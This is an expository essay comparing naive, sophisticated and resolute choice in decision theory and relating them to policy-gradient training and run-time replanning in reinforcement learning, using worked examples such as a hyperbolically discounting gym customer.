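# Policy optimization in training and replanning at run time as resolute and sophisticated choice

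## Three ways to handle a plan one may later want to abandon

Dynamic choice is the part of decision theory that deals with series of decisions over time. A person makes a plan, carries out some of it, and then can reconsider. This is usually harmless, but sometimes each choice looks right when it is made and the whole series still serves the person badly by their own standards. This is a dynamic choice problem in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). One well-studied cause is a change of preference that the person could have foreseen.

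Economists and philosophers distinguish three ways of handling a plan one may later want to abandon. A naive chooser plans as if their preferences will never change. A sophisticated chooser predicts the change and plans around it. A resolute chooser makes the plan that is best at the start and carries it out anyway.

People who build artificial agents face a decision that looks similar. They can train an agent's whole pattern of behaviour in advance and then let it run, or they can have it compare its options afresh at every step. Whether the trained agent is resolute, and the agent that keeps comparing is sophisticated or perhaps naive, depends on the details of the algorithms and on what exactly the three types are.

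### A gym membership

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a small example that distinguishes all three. Someone at the front desk of a gym can go home or buy a membership, which costs 1. A member can then go home or exercise. Exercising brings an immediate loss of 16 and a benefit of 30 one step later. Going home is worth 0 and ends the decision problem.

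This person cares less about a reward the further off it is. The present worth of a reward t steps away is its value divided by 1 + t, so a reward now counts in full, one a step away counts for half, and one two steps away counts for a third. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, and Skalse and Abate use it because a good deal of behavioural research suggests that people discount in roughly this way.

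At the front desk, the plan of buying and then exercising comes to

−1/1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1.

That beats going home at once (0), and it beats buying a membership and not using it (−1). One step later, with the membership in hand, the person does the sum again. The fee is gone whatever happens next, and what remains is

−16/1 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1.

Going home is still worth 0, so it now looks better. Nobody has learned anything in the meantime, and the underlying payoffs are the same. The effort was one step away and counted for half. Now it is immediate and counts in full, which makes it 8 worse. The benefit is also closer, but that adds only 5.

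A naive chooser buys the membership and then goes home. In every situation, it finds the plan that is best when time is counted from that point, and takes the plan's first step without checking whether it will take the rest. As judged at the front desk, it starts on the best plan but ends up with the worst available outcome, −1.

A sophisticated chooser reasons backward from its last choice. It predicts that it would go home after buying a membership, which is worth −1, so it doesn't buy one and gets 0.

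A resolute chooser buys and exercises, for a total of +1. When it is time to exercise, it still uses the weights it had at the front desk. Under those weights, the rest of the plan is worth −8 + 10 = +2, and leaving is worth 0.

It would be easy to declare the resolute chooser the winner, but that ranking is itself a front-desk ranking. Someone standing there with a membership card sees a resolute chooser about to do something worth −1 when 0 is available. Skalse and Abate accept that once preferences shift like this, there is no longer one unambiguous sense in which one way of behaving is better than another. (Under exponential discounting, where every extra step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, the three types coincide.)

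### Strotz, Hammond and McClennen

The types go back to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Economists had already noticed that people pay to limit their own future choices. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* recounts Alfred Marshall's remark that the poor would buy coal or alcohol in small amounts at retail prices rather than keep a cheaper stock at home. But Strotz was the first to explain the need for such limits by the way people discount the future.

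Strotz imagined a consumer who spreads a limited stock of consumption over some period, and asked whether this consumer would follow his own plan if he were free to reconsider it and everything turned out as he had expected. Generally he would not, because he discounts future consumption by its distance from the present. A man who cares about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday gives it the same weight as the date approaches. But if the weight depends on how far off the date is, it will change, and he may then change his mind about whether to spend the money on champagne or on something else.

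A consumer who does not foresee that he will want to abandon his plan is, in Strotz's word, a spendthrift. This naive chooser repeatedly makes the plan that looks best and then drops it, so his actual spending follows only the opening stretch of each plan. A consumer who does foresee the problem has two remedies. He can precommit by ruling out later options or putting a penalty on them. Strotz himself chose to receive his annual salary over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have used the interest. Alternatively, the consumer can practice consistent planning by choosing "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", which makes him a sophisticated chooser. Strotz thought precommitment was the better remedy when the future is certain. He thought it was rare because of risk, since people who do not know what they will want or be able to get will give something up to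 keep their options open.

Strotz left the resolute chooser out of his paper because he thought it irrational to keep following a plan that is no longer the best one merely because it once was.

The economist Peter Hammond moved the problem out of consumer theory in 1976, and gave the consistent planner the name "sophisticated". Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, retells his example of a person thinking about an addictive drug. Best of all would be to take the drug while it is harmless and then stop. Never starting comes next, and addiction is worst. Once the person has started, however, carrying on will look better than stopping. The naive chooser becomes an addict and the sophisticated chooser never starts. The resolute chooser takes the drug for a while and stops. Anyone who finds that last story hard to believe has already met the main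 worry about resolute choice. (Lotito calls the naive chooser "myopic", a word better kept for a planner whose lookahead stops after a fixed number of steps.)

Edward McClennen defended resoluteness in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He observed that the technical parts of Strotz's article dealt largely with one special case, the person who overvalues the near future. McClennen was concerned instead with people whose attitudes to risk violate expected utility theory, under which an agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes.

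One of his examples, as Lotito sets it out, does not depend on delay. A person has a 34% chance of reaching a choice between a certain $2,400 and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise gets nothing. On reaching the choice, the person would take the certain $2,400. At the start, however, the same person would rather plan to gamble, because a 33% chance of $2,500 seems better than a 34% chance of $2,400. The person can also exit at the start and receive a 34% chance of $2,401 and otherwise $1. The naive chooser turns down the exit in order to gamble but takes the certain $2,400 on reaching the choice, and so ends up $1 worse off than with the exit, win or lose. The sophisticated chooser takes the exit. The resolute chooser turns it down and gambles on reaching the choice, and so gets the prospect that all three preferred at the start.

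McClennen also distinguished the types by the principle each gives up. A naive chooser gives up agreement between plan and action. A resolute chooser gives up separability, the rule that one should choose at any point as one would if the decision began there. A sophisticated chooser keeps both but gives up the principle that a plan is equally acceptable whether it is offered as a single choice or step by step. Suppose the gym sold its plan as a package in which every step is carried out automatically once the customer signs. A sophisticated chooser would sign, since the package is worth +1, but would go home if offered the same plan one step at a time.

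### Resolution without ropes

A resolute chooser and a precommitter both end up exercising, so they can be hard to tell apart from the outside. They differ in what is still possible at the second step. Odysseus, whose order to his crew opens Strotz's paper, had them tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens but not go to them. A gym customer might take a milder measure and leave a deposit of 5 with a friend, who keeps it if the customer doesn't work out. Leaving then costs 5 while exercising still comes to −1, so the customer prefers to exercise when the time comes. By the customer's valuation at the front desk, any such arrangement is worth having if it costs less than 1 to set up.

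A resolute chooser follows the original plan without arranging anything to prevent a change of course. Someone who planned to exercise can leave without penalty, and leaving still looks better by their present evaluation, but they exercise anyway. A resolute Odysseus would stand unbound on the deck, hear the Sirens' song and stay aboard.

*Staying away* also has a drawback. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone on a coffee break who would like to watch one episode of a television show but will want a second as soon as the first ends. The sophisticated viewer therefore watches none, even though one episode seems better than none at every moment. In effect, this viewer precommits against the second episode by giving up the first, whereas a resolute viewer could watch the first and then stop.

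According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen argues that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve when resolute choice is the best outcome for the two of them together. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a similar test, described in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, under which a person should keep a resolution unless, by their present preferences, keeping it leaves them worse off than if they had never made it. The television viewer's resolution passes this test because, after one episode, stopping there still seems better than having watched nothing.

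The gym customer fails Gauthier's test. Once the customer has the membership, exercising is worth −1, while a sophisticated chooser who had made no resolution would be at home with 0. Under the test, the customer may therefore abandon the plan. Skalse and Abate's resolute chooser exercises regardless, so their version of resoluteness is stricter than that of at least one philosopher who defended it.

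*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* goes further and argues that the defence also fails for the television viewer, as long as being rational means serving one's own preferences. The viewer's preferences change after the first episode, and judged by the new ones, the best strategy all along was to watch two episodes rather than resist. This looks like a strong argument about what people have reason to do. It has less force for an engineer, who can decide that the front-desk standard is the one that counts.

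### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A *state* is the agent's situation, such as standing at the front desk or holding a membership. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and each action brings a *reward*, a number that may be negative.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation it could face. "Buy, then exercise" is a policy. "Go home at once" is one too, but the full policy must also specify what the agent would do with a membership if it bought one. That entry matters even though the agent never acts on it, since a sophisticated chooser stays away from the gym only because of what it would do with a membership.

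The *return* is the total reward of one whole run, with each reward weighted according to its delay by a *discount function*. In the gym example, that function is 1/(1 + t), and the return of buying and exercising is +1. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state onward if the agent follows a particular policy. The *Q-function* gives the expected return of taking a particular action first and then following the policy. Both depend on the policy, so buying a membership is worth +1 to an agent that will exercise and −1 to an agent that will go home.

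One can work these values out by hand with three states, but not for most problems, so engineers train a function, typically a neural network, to estimate them. This *learned evaluator* takes a state or an action and estimates how well things will go from there.

### Two designs and a proposed match

One way to build an agent is to settle all its choices in training. A training program tries out a policy over many runs, scores each run by its return from the start, and adjusts all the policy's choices together to raise the average score. In the gym example there are only three courses of action, and if training works, it settles on buying the membership and exercising. When the trained agent later holds the membership, it looks up the policy's entry for that state, which is "exercise", without weighing its options.

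The alternative is to choose at run time. At each step the agent lists the actions open to it, looks ahead as far as it can, scores the states it might reach with a learned evaluator, and takes the action with the best score. At the next state it starts over. Chess programs work this way because they cannot follow every line to the end of the game. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) describes the general procedure, which cuts off the tree of possible decisions where the analysis gets too hard and attaches to each cut a number that estimates the value of the missing part.

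Hammond also discusses the Sirens. In his version, the sailors who died on the island went wrong because their model of the decision stopped at "go near" and had no branch for what the singing would do to them. An agent that uses a learned evaluator where its search stops runs the same risk, because the evaluator's estimate must already account for what the agent will do after that point.

The hypothesis is that an agent following a policy learned in training behaves as a resolute chooser, while an agent that replans behaves as either a sophisticated or a naive one. The replanning agent would be sophisticated if its evaluator's scores reflect what it will actually do later, and naive if they reflect a best plan that it will later abandon. This hypothesis still needs testing, and it has at least two weak points.

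McClennen's resolute chooser keeps to the plan even though they would prefer the other option in a fresh choice. A trained policy may contain nothing that ranks going home above exercising. If so, it is more like the customer who signed for the package than a person of firm will, and it would act as a resolute chooser does, but not for the same reason.

Training also doesn't have to aim at the plan that is best from the start. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) notes that almost all reinforcement learning in continuous time assumes time-consistent preferences, under which the best plan at the start remains the best plan later. Its method drops that assumption. It adjusts a policy gradually, as ordinary training does, but aims for an equilibrium, which is a policy from which the agent can't gain by deviating at any single decision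 point. Training alone produces this policy, and in the gym example an agent following it would turn around at the front desk and go home.

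## When the three ways of choosing agree and when they differ

The three types behave differently at the front desk only because the gym customer discounts hyperbolically. Exact definitions show why the types behave the same under exponential discounting, and help show how far this agreement extends beyond discounting.

### The definitions

Skalse and Abate define each type by a condition on its policy. Let h stand for everything that has happened in a run so far, and |h| for the number of steps it took. If the agent follows a policy π from h onward, it will collect further rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. With a discount function d and a clock that reads n, their value is

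Vₙ(π, h) = the expected value of d(n)·r₀ + d(n+1)·r₁ + d(n+2)·r₂ + …

Setting n to 0 means discounting as if the run began at h, and setting it to |h| means doing so as if the agent were still at the start.

- A policy is resolute if, after every history h, no other policy has a higher value with the clock at |h|.
- A policy is naive if, after every history h, it takes only actions that some best policy would take there, where "best" means having the highest value with the clock at 0.
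- A policy is sophisticated if, after every history h, it takes only actions that have the highest value given that the agent will follow this same policy afterwards, again with the clock at 0.

The naive chooser thus differs from the resolute one only in evaluating plans from the current step rather than from the start. Its only difference from the sophisticated chooser is that it assumes it will follow the plan it now prefers, whereas the sophisticated chooser predicts what it will actually do later. All three conditions apply even after histories that the policy itself would never bring about.

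(Skalse and Abate also write the resolute chooser's Q-function as a formula, but the printed version leaves out the weight on the immediate reward. Read literally, it scores exercising at −16 + 10 = −6 and sends the resolute customer home. With the weight restored, exercising scores +2, as it should.)

### Exponential discounting and Bellman's principle

Under exponential discounting, a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. Skalse and Abate prove that, in this case, it is equivalent for a policy to be resolute, naive, sophisticated, or optimal in the ordinary sense.

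Moving the clock from 0 to n multiplies every value by the same positive number, γⁿ, so the ranking of the options does not change. The resolute and naive choosers therefore rank policies identically. The sophisticated chooser's policy cannot be improved by changing the action at any single point. Policy iteration, a standard algorithm that keeps swapping in better actions, stops at exactly such policies, and under exponential discounting they are optimal.

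Suppose the gym customer discounts exponentially. What they do depends on how patient they are, but all three types act alike in both cases below. With γ = 0.55, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 8.8 + 9.075 = −0.725 at the front desk, so all three go home. If they were given a free membership, exercising would be worth −16 + 16.5 = +0.5, and all three would exercise. With γ = 0.9, the full plan is worth +8.9, and all three buy and exercise.

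Behind this lies a principle that the mathematician Richard Bellman put at the centre of dynamic programming, his method for solving decision problems one stage at a time. As Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, stated it, whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must themselves be optimal for the state that results. One of his examples has two gold mines and a delicate machine that may break whenever someone uses it. To decide where to dig next, the owner needs to know how much gold each mine still holds and whether the machine works, and can forget the rest. In general, if f_N(p) is the best expected result obtainable from state p with N stages to go, then

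f_N(p) = the maximum, over the actions available in p, of the expected value of f_{N−1}(next state).

*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) describes Bellman's principle of optimality as the link between the plan made at the start and every later re-optimization. If the principle holds, re-optimizing later returns the rest of the original plan. Whether it holds depends on how the agent scores its plans. Bellman called the principle intuitive, which it is for the problems he studied.

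*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the exact condition for discounting. It lets an agent use a different list of weights at every age. The agent's plans stay consistent in all environments if and only if the weights it uses later are a constant multiple of the weights it first gave to the same dates. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward on one date and a different reward on a later date, and its original weights make the two equal in value. If the ratio between the two weights ever changes, the agent will come to prefer one of the rewards. If the other reward is then made slightly better, the agent will prefer that one at first and change its mind later.

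If an agent restarts its discount function at every step, as the naive and sophisticated choosers do, the new weights can be a multiple of the old ones only if the weight shrinks by the same factor with each step of delay. This is exponential discounting, and Strotz had already shown the same result for continuous time. An agent that never restarts the clock can use any weights and still be consistent. The resolute gym customer, for example, discounts hyperbolically but is consistent because they keep measuring delay from the time at the front desk.

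Halevy (2015) shows in *Time Consistency* that restarting the clock is a separate assumption. Preferences are stationary if, at any one moment, the ranking of two dated payments depends only on the amounts and the gap between the dates. They are time-invariant if the person restarts the clock, and time-consistent if the ranking survives the passage of time. Any two of these properties imply the third. Halevy asked students to choose between a payment that day and a slightly different one a week later. They also made this choice for payments four and five weeks away, and made it again once four weeks had passed. More than half of the 117 students in the main analysis were time-consistent, but only about three quarters of those had stationary preferences. So a person can discount non-exponentially and still keep to a plan if they don't restart the clock, and the designer of an artificial agent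 chooses whether it does.

Small departures from consistency cause little loss, as judged from the start. Lattimore and Hutter bound this loss by how much the discount weights change from step to step, so rounding errors in an exponential discounter can't cause drastic reversals of plan.

### Why an agent that remembers agrees with its own plan

The agreement doesn't really depend on discounting. Suppose an agent maximizes the expected value of u, where u is one fixed function of the entire history of a run. The function can be as strange as anyone likes. Suppose also that runs have a finite length and that the agent remembers what has happened. Let π be the best plan from the start, and let h be a point that π reaches with some positive probability P(h). By the law of total expectation,

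E[u] = P(h) · E[u | h] + (1 − P(h)) · E[u | not h].

Suppose the agent reaches h, compares its options afresh, and finds a continuation with a higher E[u | h] than the rest of π. It could have planned from the start to switch to that continuation at h and follow π everywhere else. The switch raises E[u | h]. It doesn't change P(h), because the chance of reaching h depends only on what happens before h. It doesn't change the last term either, because an agent that remembers its past can tell h from every other history and change course only there. The amended plan would therefore have a higher E[u] than π, which contradicts the assumption that π was the best plan.

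So choosing again at h cannot beat the original plan. A naive chooser predicts that it will keep following the best plan, and this prediction is correct. A sophisticated chooser works backward from its last decision, where it has no later behaviour to predict, and reaches the same value. Resolute, naive and sophisticated choosers can differ only in how they break ties.

Game theorists have long known this result. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) states it for a decision maker who forgets nothing: a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time-consistent. The paper also gives a companion result, called the "no single improvement" property, that a strategy is optimal if the decision maker cannot gain at any decision point by changing only the action there. This condition is nearly the definition of a sophisticated policy.

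The argument covers only situations that the plan reaches. A plan that is optimal from the start may still include absurd instructions for other situations, and an agent choosing afresh there would reject them. Skalse and Abate's definition of resoluteness excludes such plans by requiring the best continuation after every history.

The argument allows rewards to depend on the past. Such rewards cause no conflict as long as the agent takes the past into account when it evaluates its options. Lattimore and Hutter describe a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing two evenings in a row. Suppose pizza is worth 3, pasta is worth 2, and a repeat subtracts 2. The best plan for three evenings is pizza, pasta, pizza, for a total of 8. On the second evening, the diner remembers the pizza, values another one at 1 and pasta at 2, and orders pasta as planned. A diner who ignored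 the previous evening would depart from the plan, order pizza every time, and end up with 5.

The agent usually doesn't need to remember the whole past, either. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out the least the agent must remember. He merges two histories when they end in the same physical situation, the agent is indifferent between them under every common continuation, and the same remains true after any further step. The diner therefore needs to remember only last night's dinner. Haskell takes dynamic consistency as an axiom, so his result gives no independent reason to expect it. For some objectives that depend on the whole spread of possible returns, a proof in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that a policy based on the current state and a running stock of reward can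 do as well as one based on the full history.

### What breaks the agreement

The proof used a fixed function, an expectation, a memory, and a chance of reaching h that later choices cannot affect. If any of these is missing, the original plan and the fresh choice can differ.

- The agent restarts its discounting at each step. The gym customer plans to exercise, then doesn't want to.
- The score is not an expectation. A coin decides whether the agent gets nothing or may choose between 4 and 10, and the score is the average minus a fifth of the variance. At the start, planning to take 10 scores 5 − 5 = 0 and planning to take 4 scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, but once the coin has landed well, 10 is simply better than 4.
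- The agent loses information it once had. A driver who cannot tell the first motorway exit from the second plans to drive past both, but on reaching an exit finds it better to turn off.
- The environment responds to the policy itself. A lender who can read the agent's policy lends only if the agent will repay, but once the agent has the money it would do better to keep it.
- The agent plans against the worst an opponent could do. A poker player settles on a rate of bluffing that no opponent can exploit, but in a single hand, against an opponent whose strategy is taken as given, sees no reason to keep to that rate.

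The first item covers more than discounting. Lesmana and Pun trace inconsistency to rewards that depend on the time or state from which the agent evaluates them. An investor whose risk aversion depends on present wealth, for example, has the same problem as the gym customer. The other source of inconsistency they identify is a nonlinear function of an expectation, as in the variance. In *Who Are I*, He and Zhou (2021) state that, for a broad class of control problems, the objective is time-consistent if its terms do not depend on the moment or state of evaluation and any expected final outcome enters linearly.

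The coin example fails that test. At the start, part of the variance comes from the gap between the lucky and unlucky branches, and that part disappears when the coin lands. CVaR, the average outcome in the worst given fraction of cases, can cause a similar conflict, because which cases count as bad depends on the point at which the agent evaluates them. In the coin example, a resolute chooser would turn down 10 in favour of 4 to narrow a gap that no longer exists, which is hard to admire. But the fault may lie with the score rather than with resoluteness.

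Decision theorists use "consequentialism" for the rule that an agent should judge its options only by what can still happen, which is closely related to McClennen's separability. According to Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, an agent that violates expected utility theory but combines probabilities in the usual way cannot both obey this rule and always keep to its initial plan. The resolute chooser gives up the rule, so it still counts the half chance of nothing after the coin has ruled it out. Agents that maximize expected utility can obey the rule and still keep to their plans.

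Worst-case reasoning is a less certain cause of disagreement than the list may suggest. Bellman analysed a "game of survival" in which two players try to ruin each other, and one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each round, the first player picks the mixture of moves that maximizes the first player's chance of winning, and the second picks the mixture that minimizes it. The principle of optimality still holds because both players know how much money each has left, and a fresh analysis from that point gives the right answer. The difficulty in poker comes from hidden cards, which make what a player should do with one hand depend on what the player would have done with another.

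The proof fails at a different step if the environment can read the policy. If the lender can read the borrower's policy, changing what the borrower would do after receiving the loan changes the probability that the loan is made, so P(h) no longer depends only on what happens before h. Training that scores whole policies against this lender would favour repayment, while a replanner that treats the loan as settled would not.

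### Elapsed time, ties and mixtures

When the types choose differently, they also differ in what the agent must keep track of. In an example that Skalse and Abate call Delay, an agent chooses between a reward of 2 immediately and a reward of 3 one step later. Half of all runs begin at this choice and half begin two steps before it. With hyperbolic discounting from the start of the run, taking 2 is better in runs that begin at the choice (2 against 3/2), but waiting for 3 is better in runs that begin earlier (3/4 against 2/3). The resolute chooser therefore has to know how long the run has lasted, so no resolute policy for this problem depends only on the current state. Naive and sophisticated choosers always discount from the present, and in problems of bounded length each can use a policy that ignores elapsed time.

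This bears on the proposed match between training and resoluteness. Suppose a designer trains a policy on Delay, scores it from the start of each run, and gives it no access to the time. Always taking the 2 averages 1.333 and always waiting averages 1.125, so successful training produces a policy that takes the 2. The resolute policy would average 1.375. The trained agent therefore acts as a naive or sophisticated chooser would, even though the designer optimized the whole policy for a score measured from the start.

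When options tie, mixing two sophisticated policies can produce a policy that is not sophisticated. In Skalse and Abate's Crossroads, an agent can stop now for a reward of 1/2 or go on to a second choice, between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 a step later. At the second choice, both options are worth 1. At the first, going on is worth 1/2 if the agent will then take the 1, and 2/3 if it will wait for the 2. "Go on, then wait" is therefore a sophisticated policy. So is "stop now, and take the 1 if the second choice comes", because going on would then be no better than stopping. But a policy that mixes the two equally at each choice is not sophisticated, because it stops half the time even though going on is now worth 7/12 and stopping is worth only 1/2.

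No single table of scores can therefore pick out all and only the sophisticated policies, though such a table exists for the resolute and naive types. Skalse and Abate avoid this problem by selecting the sophisticated policy that gives tied actions equal probability. Exactly one such policy exists in any problem of bounded length.

If runs can be arbitrarily long, a sophisticated agent may need to randomize. In another of their examples, the agent can repeatedly collect a reward of 1, each time with a 1% chance that the run ends, or set off toward a reward of 100 that arrives after 29 steps. If it expects to go on collecting forever, setting off is better, with a value of about 3.3 against 3.0. If it expects to set off at the next opportunity, collecting once more is better, with a value of about 4.1. A policy that depends only on the current state can therefore be sophisticated here only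 if it randomizes.

A correct forecast does not guarantee a better result either. He and Zhou cite work by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin on people who give too much weight to the present and must decide when to take an immediate reward. Sophisticated people tend to take it too early because they foresee their own later impatience, and they can do worse in the long run than naive people.

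### Standard expected-return training

Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly stays within the conditions of the proof. It maximizes an expected return with exponential discounting, or with no discounting in runs of fixed length. If the agent can also see everything relevant in its current state, and the environment doesn't react to the policy as such, a perfectly trained policy and a replanner with an exact evaluator will choose equally good actions at every point the agent reaches. The labels "resolute" and "sophisticated" then describe how each arrived at its action, and are no reason to expect different behaviour.

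A planner with a fixed search depth is an exception in principle, because it moves its horizon forward at every step. Lattimore and Hutter give an extreme example. An agent that looks two steps ahead can take a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. It can then take 2/3 or wait for 3/4, so it waits again. The offer keeps improving, so the agent never collects a reward. Game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth, but Lattimore and Hutter observe that such serious inconsistency seems rare among them, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

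## What optimizing a whole policy in training converges to

The usual way to optimize a whole policy is policy-gradient training. The policy has adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine the probability of every action in every state. In a neural network, they are the connection weights. Training repeats a short loop:

1. Run the current policy many times, drawing each action at random from the policy's probabilities.
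2. Score each run by its return, counting delays from the start of the run.
3. Adjust the parameters a little, so that the actions in high-scoring runs become more likely and those in low-scoring runs less likely.
4. Start again with the adjusted policy.

The loop tries to raise a single number, the expected score:

J(θ) = the expected value of G, where G = d(0)·r₀ + d(1)·r₁ + d(2)·r₂ + …

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, and d and r are the discount weights and rewards, as before. The gradient ∇J lists the slope of J in each parameter, and training moves θ a small step in that direction. The formula is

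∇J(θ) = the expected value of G · [∇log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + …],

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Each term in the bracket is an adjustment that makes one of the run's actions more likely. The run's score determines the size of the adjustment, and a negative score reverses it. The environment's own probabilities drop out because they don't depend on θ, so the method needs no model of the environment. It works with any discount function, and it extends to scores such as CVaR and to agents that forget, with complications of their own.

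An action can't change earlier rewards, so engineers usually credit the action at step t only with the rewards from that step on, d(t)·r_t + d(t+1)·r_{t+1} + …. This leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes estimates of it less noisy. The weights in this sum are still based on time since the start of the run, which matters a great deal in the gym example.

### Training the gym customer

Let p be the chance that the customer buys a membership, and q the chance that a customer with a membership exercises. Buying and exercising scores +1, buying and leaving scores −1, and going home at once scores 0. The expected score is

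J = p·[q·(+1) + (1 − q)·(−1)] = p(2q − 1),

with a slope of 2q − 1 in p and 2p in q. Each slope is the chance of reaching a decision multiplied by the advantage of one option over the other, as judged from the front desk. Every run reaches the front desk, where buying is worth 2q − 1 more than going home. A fraction p of runs reaches the second decision, where exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2 more than leaving.

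The simplest training method for this problem is projected gradient ascent. It moves p and q by a small multiple of their slopes, then resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. If both start at 1/2, a quarter of the runs buy and exercise, scoring +1, which makes both choices more likely, and another quarter buy and leave, scoring −1, which makes both less likely. The two effects on buying cancel, but both favour exercising, so q rises first. Once q is above 1/2, buying has a positive average score and p rises too. With a step size of 0.1, training reaches p = q = 1, the resolute plan, after eight steps.

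Now suppose p starts at 0.2 and q at 0.1. Most customers who buy waste the membership, so the slope in p is −0.8. The slope in q is positive, but only 0.4, because few runs reach the second decision. After three steps, p is 0 and q has risen to about 0.17. Training stops there because no run reaches the second decision and, at the current q, buying is worse than not buying.

The boundary between the two results is the line p + q = 1/2. Each step multiplies the quantity p + q − 1/2 by the same factor, slightly above 1, so a positive value grows and a negative one becomes more negative until p or q reaches a limit. With small steps, training therefore finds the resolute plan if p + q starts above 1/2, and otherwise ends at going home. (If every starting point were equally likely, one in eight would fail.)

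The trained policy goes home, as the sophisticated chooser does, but it came to do so differently. It is stuck at a score of 0 when +1 is available. It also isn't a sophisticated policy in Skalse and Abate's sense, because it would exercise 17% of the time if given a membership, and a sophisticated policy never would.

### Restarting the clock during training

An engineer could easily make one small change to this procedure, and train each action on the return measured from that action's own time. Nothing changes at the front desk, where the clock reads 0 anyway. At the second decision, however, exercising is now worth −16 + 15 = −1 compared with leaving. The pushes on the two probabilities become

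2q − 1 on p, and −p on q.

As long as the policy buys a membership in some runs, q falls. Once q is below 1/2, p falls too, and training ends at going home from every starting point. If training starts at p = q = 1/2 and takes very small steps, it ends with p = 0 and q at about 0.15. q stays above 0 only because the policy stops buying before q reaches 0. If the engineer started some runs with a membership already bought, q would continue to 0 and training would produce the full sophisticated policy.

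Both versions use the same loop, rewards and discount function. One converges to the resolute plan and the other to the sophisticated plan because they measure delay from different times.

The restarted version also no longer climbs any single score. If two slopes belong to one smooth function, the rate at which the first changes with q must equal the rate at which the second changes with p. Both rates are 2 for the original slopes, but they are 2 and −1 for the restarted pushes, so no smooth function of p and q has those pushes as its slopes. Each decision improves by its own standard while the other changes, much as in a game between two players. Lesmana and Pun treat sophisticated choice as such a game, with the agent's selves at different times as the players.

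Researchers have built larger agents of both kinds. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* uses gradient training to find an equilibrium policy. The method holds fixed some auxiliary functions describing how the agent will evaluate outcomes later, improves the policy with an ordinary gradient step, then refits the functions to the new policy and repeats. In two investment problems, one with a penalty on variance and one with non-exponential discounting, the learned policies came close to the known equilibria. Results varied noticeably more across training runs with non-exponential discounting than with exponential discounting.

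In the other direction, a method that learns action values rather than following a policy gradient can find the start-based plan. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, criticize an earlier hyperbolic agent by Fedus and colleagues because it pursues an objective that "resets at every time step". Their own agent keeps the original clock. Its values satisfy

Q_t(s, a) = the immediate reward + [d(t+1)/d(t)] · the best Q_{t+1} in the next state,

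so the step number t has to be part of what the agent observes. In the gym, at the second decision, this gives −16 + (2/3)·30 = +4 for exercising. That is the front-desk value of +2 divided by the weight of 1/2 that the front desk gives to that step, so the ranking is the resolute one.

Moghimi and colleagues trained both versions on 50 Atari video games, with the same hyperbolic discounting. The start-based agent did better in 39 of them, and its median improvement over all 50 was 18%. An agent that could see the time but still restarted its objective did not do as well, so seeing the time does not by itself explain the improvement. The training runs were fairly short, with three per game. The comparison also measured performance over whole games, which is closer to the start-based objective than to anything a later self might prefer. The result is still good evidence that the choice of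 clock matters outside toy problems.

### The discount factor that most code leaves out

Ordinary training code contains a version of the restarted clock. With exponential discounting, the rewards that follow step t, weighted from the start, equal γᵗ times the return measured from step t. The exact gradient is therefore

∇J(θ) = the expected value of the sum over t of γᵗ · ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · Q(s_t, a_t).

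Actor-critic programs train a policy, the actor, using a learned critic that estimates Q. They generally discount inside the critic but leave out the factor γᵗ that would multiply the gradient term for step t. *Augment-Reinforce-Merge Policy Gradient for Binary Stochastic Policy* (2019) reports that, in practice, this factor shrinks the contribution of late steps and leads to poor results. With γ = 0.99, step 500 would have a weight of less than 1%.

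Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, showed that the shortened formula need not be the gradient of any objective. For every γ below 1, they give a problem with two decisions, similar to the gym example, in which the formula fails the test of matching slopes that the restarted gym pushes also fail. Their October 2026 revision corrects parts of the mathematics but keeps this result.

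Nota and Thomas also found a case where the shortened update leads to the worst possible policy. One parameter controls the choice between two actions in every state, and γ is 0, so only immediate rewards count. The first action is better by 2 at the start and worse by 4 at the next step, and afterwards it leads to a reward of 100. Always taking the first action is best both with and without discounting. The exact gradient gives no weight to the second step, so following it leads to the best policy. The shortened update weights both steps equally, so the loss of 4 outweighs the gain of 2, and training converges to always taking the second action, for a total reward of −99 instead of +99. They add that similar examples exist for γ of 0.99 and higher if runs are long enough.

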